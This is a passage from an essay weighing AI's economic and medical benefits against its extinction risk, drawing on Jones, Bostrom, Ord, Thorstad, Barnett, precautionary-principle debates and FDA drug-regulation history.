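The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption in every later year, but carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, so it makes sense to continue. When a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the gain and the loss are equal and society should switch the AI off. The size of the population and the discount rate don't matter here, because they multiply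 both sides equally.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times average annual consumption. A typical value for the life of a 40-year-old American is about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

In the logarithmic case, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. With today's consumption set to 1, both well-being and the value of a year of life are 6 + ln *c*. They reach 10 when ln *c* is 4, after income has risen about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth a year, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%.

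A planner with these preferences should therefore accept a one in three chance of killing everyone, even though the expected gain is small. A 67% chance of a well-being of 10 gives people an expected well-being of 6.7, which is 12% more than their current level of 6.

The result is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 1.5%, the AI should run for less than seven years. If it is 2%, the AI should never run, because *g* ÷ δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. Jones says he made up the values of 1% and 2%, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between them.

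### Why extra income justifies little risk

Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, to describe how fast extra money loses value as income rises. When someone's income doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable to them if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), a quarter as valuable if γ is 2, and an eighth as valuable if γ is 3.

When γ is 2, Jones's formula for well-being becomes 7 − 1/*c*. Doubling today's income raises well-being from 6 to 6.5, a second doubling raises it to 6.75, and no income can raise it above 7. In this case, the AI should run for only 4.5 years, which raises income by 57% at a 4% risk of extinction. When γ is 3, it should run for 2.4 years at a 2% risk.

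Jones's second model is more realistic. Growth takes time, incomes rise by 2% a year even without AI, and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. Society either adopts AI and takes a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. The row for 1.5, a value in line with empirical estimates, applies Jones's formula to a case he doesn't report.

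| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite income would justify only a 7% risk. If incomes would otherwise stand still, it would justify a 14% risk, because well-being could rise from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement without AI, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

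Jones leans towards values of γ above 1. A planner with logarithmic preferences (γ = 1) would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income, which he finds unappealing. Values above 1 imply a ceiling on well-being, but that ceiling may not be fixed. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post that extends Jones's model, mentions an argument by Philip Trammell that new products let the rich live better than any amount of money once allowed. For example, a medieval king couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI leads to products that nobody can buy today, growth may be worth more than the table suggests.

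### Why better medicine justifies more

The last column of the table is much less sensitive to risk aversion. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, and Jones points out that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are measured in the same units.

The figure of about 25% follows from the discount rate. Jones discounts future well-being by 2% a year, half of which reflects the chance of dying. At that rate, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 50 years today. If AI halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5% and the stream is worth about 67 years. Since 50 is about 75% of 67, a 25% risk of extinction would cancel the gain.

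Halving mortality is a very large improvement, equivalent in the model to raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In the earlier cautious estimate of AI medicine, AI eventually prevents only a tenth of deaths. With that reduction in the death rate, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 9.7% when γ is 2. That is a third of the level with halved mortality, but twice the level with income growth alone.

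All these limits, like Bostrom's 97%, come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. To judge a delay, we need to know how much it must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose γ is 2 and the one-time risk is 3%. If AI brings only faster growth, a year's delay is worthwhile in Jones's model if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. If AI also halves mortality, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points. Safety research that removed a tenth of the risk in a year would lower it by 0.3 points, which is enough to justify waiting if AI brings only faster growth, but not if it also halves mortality. Accelerationists therefore have a much stronger case when they argue from medical benefits than from wealth.

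### Pausing before the AI runs

In Jones's first model, incomes stop growing when the AI stops running. Houlden lets incomes grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over the years in which the AI runs. In one case with almost logarithmic utility, these changes cut the best running time from 37 years to 15. AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that would have been richer even without AI.

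For exactly logarithmic preferences, the value of a year of life at which to stop falls from *g* ÷ δ to

(*g* − *g*₀) ÷ δ − *g*₀ ÷ ρ

where *g*₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the value is 7.6, so the AI should run for 16 years instead of 40. At a discount rate of 1%, it is 6, so society should never start.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety research, assuming that AI brings 30% growth and that the pause lowers AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, while the loss when the pause reduces welfare is around 0.4%.

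Houlden then let the planner choose how long to pause. In his original results, the best choice for the more risk-averse planners was not to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had found solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

The error matters because risk-averse planners can have good reason to wait. Under Houlden's assumptions, with γ at 2, a discount rate of 2%, and a yearly risk that falls by about a tenth for each year of pausing, a society that starts at once should run the AI for 2.4 years, which doubles incomes at a 2.4% risk of extinction. It does better if it pauses for about 14 years and then runs the AI for six, because incomes rise sixfold during those six years and the total risk is 1.5%. This calculation leaves out medicine, so it doesn't count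 people who would die waiting for a cure.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. Their planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table of results supports the higher figure.) The limit falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic preferences.

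In the preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. At a 3% discount rate, everything after that date has about 0.28% of the total weight.

Most of the difference from Jones's result comes from the value of life in each model. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at a consumption of one unit, which they describe as a subsistence level, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 units. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For an average American, that would be $17 million a year. Using Jones's value of life with everything else unchanged raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

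Jones's value is more credible because it is close to the one American agencies use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Growiec and Prettner's better argument for caution is that other people live on after one person's death but not after extinction, which was the objection raised earlier to Bostrom's surgery comparison. This difference is a good reason to add a separate value for humanity's survival, but not to multiply the value of everyone's life by 70.

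### Paying for safety

Society can give up income for safety by delaying AI or by spending money on safety research while development continues. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much would be worth spending, counting only the interests of people already alive.

Jones starts from Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people limited their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount to give up. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the GDP per person of $85,000.

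How much of this is worth spending depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of income that society spends on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

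In Jones's fuller model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The model assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. The ten-year programme would then lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. When Jones varies the assumptions, the best amount averages more than 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases. It can be zero if the risk is low and research achieves little.

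The results depend heavily on how effective the spending is, which is a guess. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and it is hard to know how much useful research that would buy. The value of the risk reduction is easier to defend. If a slowdown lowered the risk by one percentage point, it could be worthwhile for Americans even if it cost them a year's income. Deaths from delayed cures would have to be counted separately.

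Growiec and Prettner find a still greater willingness to pay. Even their planner with logarithmic preferences would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In their model, AI raises incomes by 30% a year, which would make up for the sacrifice in about seven years, so the figure is less absurd than it sounds. But people would have to live through those years, and the calculation assumes that the growth comes.

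### One planner, one income

Jones's models have a single planner who can start the AI and switch it off. Companies in a race may be unable to stop. With γ at 2, the planner would run the AI for 4.5 years, but if nobody could switch it off for 40 years, average well-being would fall from 6 to about 4.7, and the planner should not start it.

These models also assume that the planner knows the risk. People may learn more about it while they wait, and the models leave out this additional reason to pause.

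Everyone in the models also has the same income, although rich and poor people should want different things. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should want the AI to run for about 11 years, at an 11% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average should never want it to start. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says poorer countries might tolerate more risk for this reason. That is a serious objection to letting rich countries alone decide on a slowdown, provided poor countries would share in the growth.

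At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, an American with average consumption benefits from running the AI only if their own income grows by more than 6% a year. If AI raises average income by 10% but most of the money goes to people who own AI companies, the risk can look justified on average even though most people should reject it. Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who may end up choosing for everyone.

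## Adding future generations

The comparisons so far have counted only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. His 2026 paper doesn't contradict this, because it leaves future generations out.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's argument starts as a case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If a civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at once. If each lived for about a century, every century of delay in reaching that stage would mean 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion a second, compared with about two deaths a second today. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives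 a second.

But extinction would lose all of these lives, while a delay loses only a small part of them. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Suppose that humanity's future would last a billion years and that each year of it is equally valuable. Then

Value of removing one percentage point of risk = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10 million years

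Each year of delay loses one of those billion years, so lowering the risk by one percentage point outweighs any delay shorter than ten million years. The number of people doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the gain from lower risk. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

The argument doesn't depend on humanity spreading to other galaxies. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers a future of a million years, about as long as a typical species survives. Bringing all progress forward by a year would then be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, because advancing progress by a year might take as much work as everyone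 on Earth does in a year.

Bostrom's ratio can't justify actually waiting millions of years, because something else would probably kill everyone during the wait. Other threats matter for short delays too. Under the earlier rule for weighing AI against them, with their risk at 0.1% a year, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by up to 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a million times the one in a billion above. So for someone who counts future generations, the best reason to hurry is to escape other threats to humanity's survival, and the trillions of lives lost each second hardly affect the decision.

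### If all progress came a year sooner

Many arguments for faster progress rest on the assumption that people gain overall if a better world arrives sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord shows that whether they do depends on how humanity ends.

Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, for a total of 15. A burst of progress then puts everything a year ahead. If the end date stays the same, the five years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. If the end also comes a year sooner, only the years worth 2, 3, 4 and 5 remain, for a total of 14. In general, a year's progress adds the difference in value between a year at the end and a year now if the end date is fixed, but loses the value of a year at today's level if the end date also moves up by a year.

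Faster progress would bring humanity's end sooner if people destroy themselves with a new technology, because they would develop that technology earlier. It wouldn't change the date if humanity lasts until an asteroid hits or the sun burns out. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress.

Faster progress would bring a catastrophe caused by AI sooner. Counting the patients whom earlier cures would save doesn't change the result, because those lives are already included in what makes each later year better. The loss is only one year of a future that could last millions of years, so Ord's result is a weak reason to slow all progress equally. It is a better reason to change the order of developments, for example by speeding up safety research and institutional reform so that they come before dangerous technology. In *The Returns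 to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) weighs a similar trade-off for biology, where faster science improves health and incomes but also lets people misuse new tools sooner.

Advocates of progress can reply that speed shortens the time humanity spends in danger, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Ord accepts that if a leap forward skips a year's worth of risk, it may be good even when humanity's end date moves. Progress could also protect people from natural disasters, but he doubts this would help much. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the natural risk of an existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 over the next century and the total risk at one in six. He also does not dispute that progress is better than permanent stagnation.

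### Discounting later generations

Many economists would reply to Ord by discounting the future. Faster progress then looks good even if it brings the end closer, because the good years come sooner. Discounting also removes most of Bostrom's astronomical stakes. At 3% a year, about seven trillion lives a thousand years from now count for as much as one life today.

Ord finds this troubling, because it defends progress by giving less weight to the people who will be alive at the end. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches somebody else, even if they are impatient about their own. But without discounting, *The Economics of p(doom)* points out, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, so any chance of securing it would be worth any finite sacrifice. Ord avoids this problem by considering only futures that end.

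A less controversial reason to discount is that later generations may never exist. *The discount rate is not zero* argues that the discount rate should equal the chance of catastrophe, and that this chance is likely to stay above zero because people will keep inventing new threats. If so, humanity's future may be much shorter than Bostrom assumes.

### A future that may be short anyway

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this idea in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, so surviving this century doesn't make the next one safer. If the risk is 20% and humanity survives this century, it lasts five centuries on average, including this one. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is then worth 1% of 500 years, or five years, rather than ten million.

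In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable. If their value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk to 18% is worth 4.5 centuries at today's level, which is large but hardly astronomical.

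The result changes if we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which danger is high now but will soon fall for good. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk to 18% is worth 160 centuries. If the perils last 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out in a later one.

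Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a drop (greater wisdom, more spending on safety as people get richer, and the settlement of space) and finds none convincing. He doubts, for instance, that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perils, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. That possibility matters more than the other three for a decision about the speed of AI. Accelerationists who expect a safe superintelligence to contain every other threat should also expect a very long future after it, so they should expect a greater loss if developers fail to make it safe.

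Critics of Thorstad say that lasting safety can matter even if it is unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a 5 or 10% chance of it would be reasonable. A 5% chance of a billion years adds 50 million years on average, so removing one percentage point of risk would still be worth 500,000 years. Readers of Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* added that a population spread over many worlds should be harder to wipe out. They also argued that the risk was low for most of history, so it wouldn't be surprising if it became low again. Thorstad answered that a good chance of surviving indefinitely requires the risk to keep falling quickly, and that somebody has to explain why it would. He is right to ask for an explanation, but the lack of one isn't enough to support his conclusion, which requires near certainty that lasting safety won't happen.

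### If AI took humanity's place

An AI that killed everyone might carry on without us, whereas an asteroid that did so would end civilisation. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that this difference undermines the usual case for delaying AI.

If AIs replaced us, the astronomical future could still happen, because AIs able to take over the world could presumably go on to settle the galaxy. Barnett expects many of them to have complex preferences, and they might be conscious, particularly if consciousness depends on what a mind computes rather than what it is made of. A strict utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, and so has no reason to prefer a galaxy of happy people to one of equally happy AIs.

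The catastrophe would then mainly harm the people alive at the time. Barnett agrees that their deaths would be terrible, but he sees a takeover as closer to one generation dying and another replacing it than to an asteroid strike. He concludes that people who delay AI for the sake of the distant future are favouring their own species. He accepts that a utilitarian could still defend delay by showing that AIs would feel nothing or would cause great suffering, but says that people rarely offer evidence for either.

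Without the astronomical stakes, the decision depends on people now alive, and Barnett thinks their interests often favour speed. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If AI could have prevented every death in those years, the pause would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, while lowering everyone's risk by one percentage point. That death toll is an upper limit. At one eighth of it, as in the first example of the earlier formula, the deaths come to about 1% of the population, which nearly equals the reduction in risk.

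Critics reply that Barnett assumes too much about AI minds, since a system can pursue goals without feeling anything, and a galaxy of unfeeling machines may be worth no more than an empty one. They add that each human generation shares most of its values with the next through common genes and culture, while an AI that has escaped its developers' control may have very different values. Barnett answers that people also disagree about values and that training AIs on human data will shape theirs. He says an AI civilisation could be better or worse than ours by impartial standards, so we should suspend judgement.

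It is hard to suspend judgement when the numbers are this large, because even a small difference in value between the two futures matters. If an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one on average, a takeover loses a tenth of the future's value, and removing one point of risk is still worth a million years. Even at 99.9%, it is worth 10,000 years. If the AI civilisation would be worth slightly more than ours, then by the same arithmetic we should welcome a takeover. Barnett's claim that only the living are at stake therefore holds only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value, or if the difference is too uncertain to guide a decision. The second condition is more plausible, and such uncertainty is a general problem for claims about the distant future.

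People who learned to control AI could also choose to create conscious AIs, and would have more influence over whether those AIs were happy. So a utilitarian who cares about AIs may still want a delay if it makes a good future for AIs more likely.

### Why some people would leave future generations out

On a person-affecting view, a happy person who never comes to exist has lost nothing. Bostrom explained in 2003 why this view excludes nearly everyone not yet born. Any large decision changes when people conceive children, and therefore which children they have. A child born after a pause in AI would probably never have existed without the pause, so it can't have made that child better or worse off.

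Bostrom wrote that if nobody alive could expect to see an advanced civilisation, extinction would shorten each living person's life by about 40 years on average. He called that a large disaster, but one comparable to poverty or disease. If some living people might survive to benefit, both speed and safety matter to them. He addresses this problem with his timing models.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. If only the deaths of existing people count, the second war is about 1% worse than the first. Parfit thought the second war was many times worse because of all the people who would never live, and anyone who agrees with him has a reason to reject the person-affecting view.

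Barnett offers a thought experiment that supports the opposite view. In the first future, everyone now alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia, then dies peacefully and leaves the world to sentient aliens. In the second, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. Barnett suspects most people would choose the first. They probably would, but someone can make that choice and still care a great deal about humanity's survival.

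### What a year's delay has to achieve

The views lead to very different break-even points for a one-year delay. If life after AI would last *L* years on average, removing one percentage point of risk is worth *L* ÷ 100 years. A year's delay loses at most one year of that life, so it is worthwhile if it removes more than 100 ÷ *L* percentage points of risk. Discounting shortens *L*. At 3% a year, an endless future counts as about 33 years. For people now alive, the first figure in the table comes from dividing the earlier estimates of deaths from delayed cures by the world's population, and the second comes from Bostrom's timing rule with today's death rate.

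| Who counts, and for how long | *L* in years | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, for a billion years | 1 billion | 0.0000001 |
| The same, if an AI successor is worth 90% as much | 100 million | 0.000001 |
| Everyone, for a million years | 1 million | 0.0001 |
| Everyone, with a 1% extinction risk each century | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Everyone, with a 20% extinction risk each century | 500 | 0.2 |
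| Everyone, discounted at 3% a year | 33 | 3 |
| People now alive, if AI brings ordinary cures | – | 0.015 to 0.4 |
| People now alive, if AI brings 1,400-year lives and the risk starts at 10% | – | 0.6 |

If a safe AI would end other threats to humanity's survival, the risk reductions required in the table rise by up to 0.1 percentage points, on the earlier assumption about those threats. Someone who expects a year's delay to cut the risk by half a percentage point should then support it in every case except the discounted one and the one with 1,400-year lives. If the delay would instead raise the risk, counting future generations makes the case against it just as strong.

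The discounted case favours speed more than counting only the living does, because it assumes that life after AI would be so much better, or enjoyed by so many more people, that a year of life today is worth almost nothing by comparison. If a year after AI were worth only twice as much as a year now, the figure would be at most 1.5 points.

If someone who is unsure which view is right averages them, a weight of just 1% on the billion-year future adds ten million years to the average and outweighs everything else. The moral parliament that Bostrom mentions avoids this because a view doesn't get more votes for having larger numbers.

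## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Using these break-even points requires an estimate of how much a year's delay would lower the risk, which nobody has measured. Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but can't defend any odds. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule-making since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that it does not account well for disasters whose probability nobody can quantify, and that specialists haven't agreed on a replacement.

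In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues that choices can imply probabilities without those probabilities being reliable. His example is his two Labradors, whose choices imply probabilities about cars and strangers. He is replying to economists who deny that the problem exists, such as Milton Friedman, who thought we could treat people as if they gave every event a probability because their choices imply one. Sunstein also rejects treating all outcomes as equally likely. With AI, the result would depend on how someone listed the outcomes. "Catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would get 50% each, but splitting "no catastrophe" into "stagnation" and "prosperity" would cut the chance of catastrophe to 33%.

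### Who has to prove their case

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without reliable odds, and it has a weak and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 adopted the strong form. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and wanted the activity's proponents to bear the burden of proof.

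Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, governments can't ignore the danger from AI just because nobody has proved it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law could, in theory, require precautionary regulation even though the danger is unsettled. Under the strong form, developers would have to show that a powerful model was safe before they built it.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form as a truism but objects that the strong form forbids both action and inaction. A ban on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal. Strict testing protects some patients from harmful drugs but keeps others from drugs they need. With AI, developers can't prove that a model will kill nobody, and advocates of a pause can't prove that nobody will die waiting for a cure. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they dislike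 losses more than they value gains and wrongly assume that nature is benign.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a rule about who has to do the research. A firm that must show its product is safe has a reason to study the dangers. The Wingspread statement, quoted in full in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, also calls for decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action. These points answer the charge that the principle is paralysing. But a regulator who examines every alternative has to count the patients who die waiting, so the burden of proof no longer settles the decision.

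The futurist Max More proposed the opposite default in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), putting the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. He wants regulators to treat natural risks on the same basis as technological ones, deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and count lost opportunities against a restriction. Ageing is a natural and proven threat, so these rules favour speed. However, More also gives priority to irreversible harm and allows restrictions when a harm is both severe and significantly probable. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% could therefore support a slowdown under More's principle.

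Under deep uncertainty, neither side can prove its case, so whoever assigns the burden of proof largely decides the outcome. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who suggest a better way to choose. They see a case for precaution when one option is well understood and the other could bring many surprises, most of them unpleasant. An estimate based on known dangers then understates the harm of the second option. Advanced AI could certainly bring more surprises than ordinary medical research, but it is less clear that most would be unpleasant. Accelerationists can point to earlier technologies that turned out far more useful than anyone expected.

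### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which option A is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while option B is worth 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Maximin favours A because its worst outcome is 6, while B's is 5. But if the first scenario had a 99% chance, A would be worth 7.0 on average and B 14.9, so following maximin would be foolish.

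The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls, he sets four conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

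Buying insurance is his everyday example. A household gives up a premium it will hardly miss and avoids a loss it couldn't bear.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson calls AI a prime case for maximin. He argues that experts see a substantial danger but can't put a precise number on it, and that waiting for a precise number could mean acting too late. His argument is a good answer to people who would ignore the risk because it is uncertain, but it doesn't show that AI meets all four of Gardiner's conditions.

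AI comes closest to meeting the fourth condition. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution all seem to require a realistic possibility of harm, and survey medians of 5 to 10% suggest that extinction by AI is realistic. The first condition holds only in part. The survey figures are judgements, but they are better than nothing, and Sunstein thinks regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

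The second condition causes the most trouble. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A healthy 30-year-old might not much mind waiting another year for those gains, but someone with a fatal disease could die before they arrive. The condition is therefore easier to meet for a short delay that exempts medical tools than for a permanent ban. On another reading, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Aldred, the condition holds whenever an outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it. Many people would say this of extinction. But if no gain could justify any realistic chance of extinction, people would also have to give up many other technologies.

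The third condition requires that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a delay guarantees very little. While careful developers wait, a careless rival could build the dangerous system, or a nuclear war could kill everyone. If both speed and delay could realistically end in extinction, they have the same worst case, and maximin can't choose between them. If only people now alive count, even a permanent ban may end with all of them dead of ordinary causes, though much later.

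Maximin also becomes unworkable when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand hazards, each with an unknown chance of catastrophe, as well as less severe hazards that are up to 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for the second.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) explores a milder rule that gives worst cases extra weight without ignoring everything else. For instance, someone who gave each death from extinction twice the weight of a death from disease would accept a delay that led to as many as 160 million deaths from disease, instead of 80 million, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Sunstein's position is also fairly close to that of the advocates of precaution. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a catastrophe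 is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, but he wants regulators to consider how much they would give up.

### Two kinds of error in approving drugs

Drug regulators have long faced a similar choice. They can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. Demanding stronger evidence makes the first error rarer and the second more common, unless companies also find better ways to test.

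In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up the application and asked for more evidence of safety. In 1962, Congress responded with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Kelsey had already kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, so the case supports careful safety reviews but not necessarily the requirement to prove effectiveness.

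In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the 1962 law had affected patients. He predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market two years earlier, since a drug then took about two years to develop. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the FDA, the model matched the record before 1962 and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16.

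Peltzman then compared the value patients lost from the missing drugs with the money they saved by no longer buying drugs that didn't work. He measured the lost value using consumer surplus, the amount people would pay for something beyond its price, and supplemented it with experts' evaluations of drugs. The lost benefits greatly exceeded the savings. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases, or $300 million to $400 million a year according to *Spotlight* in the magazine Reason (1976).

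This estimate's weakest assumption is that the law caused the whole fall in new drugs. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had not passed the American law, so economists later used British companies as a comparison group. Peltzman's totals are in money, so they don't show how many people died.

Later estimates have looked at looser rules instead of tighter ones. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, combines a model of the industry with data on companies entering the market. It finds that after a 2017 change made it easier to sell generic drugs, more companies made them and prices fell. Consumers gained more from this than they lost from weaker incentives to invent new drugs. The paper also finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Charles Hooper and David Henderson go further in an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide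 Disasters*. They argue that the 1962 law did more damage than thalidomide because, for six decades, people died for lack of drugs that companies never developed. They may be right, but that depends on how good those drugs would have been, which nobody can observe.

This history gives accelerationists good evidence that caution can cause deaths that no one notices. But drug regulation is a poor comparison for the risk of extinction from AI. Companies test a drug on a small number of people before millions take it, and regulators can withdraw it if it proves harmful. Regulators also make many such decisions, so good drugs can make up for bad ones.

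Suppose that one drug in 50 kills 10,000 people before regulators withdraw it, and the other 49 save 1,000 people each. Approving all 50 saves 39,000 lives on balance. Now suppose that each of 50 technologies has an independent 2% chance of killing everyone. If humanity adopts them all, it has only a 36% chance of surviving, and if it doesn't survive, nobody is left to benefit from the safe ones. Drug approval is therefore a better guide to AI accidents that people could survive and correct than to ones that would kill everyone.

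### When extreme losses dominate the sum

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) showed how unlikely disasters can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. Whether they do depends on how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. If it falls slowly, the distribution has a "fat tail".

Jones's formula for well-being shows how this works. When γ is 2, the formula is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income. Today's income is 1, so well-being today is 6. In the table, each further tenfold fall in income is either a fifth or a twentieth as likely as the one before.

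| Income falls to | Loss of well-being | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: expected loss | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| One hundredth | 99 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| One thousandth | 999 | 0.04% | 0.40 | 0.0025% | 0.025 |

With the thin tail, the expected losses shrink at each step and add up to about 0.19. With the fat tail, they double at each step, so the total is infinite and no finite payment to avoid the danger would be too large. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally when people have little data, because they can't rule out that outcomes vary much more than they have seen so far.

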